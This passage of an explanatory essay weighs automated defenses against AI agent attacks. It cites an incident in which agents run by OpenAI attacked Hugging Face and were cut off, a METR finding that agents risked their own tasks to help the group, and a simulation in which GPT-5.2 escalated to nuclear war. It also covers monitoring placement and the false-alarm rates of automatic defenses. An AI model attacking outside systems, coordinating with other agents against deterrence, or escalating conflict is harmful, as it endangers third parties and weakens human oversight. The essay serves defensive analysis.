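Punishing the agents would probably do little. METR found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. The threat of a shutdown might not deter a group whose members behave like this. A penalty is more likely to work on the company or government that runs the agents, which has money and a reputation to lose.

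### Automatic defenses and their mistakes

Outsiders can also use AI to respond. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese AI model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the agents' behavior as unsafe. If so, the main problem was where OpenAI had installed its monitoring, which is easier to fix than having no way to detect such attacks. However, OpenAI was the company responsible, and it made this claim after the details of the attack were known.

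Faster detection also produces more mistakes when real attacks are rare. Suppose a monitoring system examines 10,000 unusual events a year, of which 10 are attacks. It catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless events, or about 100, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. A person with a few days can sort through the alarms, but a system that retaliates within seconds would usually hit someone who had not attacked.

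In the worked model, an outsider's threshold for intervening rose from 0.20 to 0.44 when it was only 60 percent sure that it was seeing an attack. If deciding in seven hours leaves the outsider with that much doubt, a two-day challenger can take 0.44 without drawing it in. That is still less than the 0.60 the challenger could take if the outsider waited five days to be certain, so deciding quickly can be worth some mistakes. The number worth accepting depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

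In Payne's simulation, accidents sometimes made a nuclear move more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe move it had chosen. An automatic system on the other side would have had no way to tell that the escalation was accidental. A human leader might not have known either, but could have delayed a response and asked. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* makes the related point that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down, so the ability to act very fast can be a weakness.

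Even a simple pause in trading can backfire. In January 2016 China began halting all stock trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and closing the market for the day after a fall of 7 percent. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the next halt. Regulators then suspended the rule.

Automatic responses are safest when people can easily undo them. Blocking an account or holding a payment for an hour does little damage if the alarm was false, and it gives people time to find out what happened. Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before anyone knew whose they were. Striking back automatically would have meant guessing who the attacker was, and a criminal group or a hostile government might have seemed much more likely than an American company running a test.
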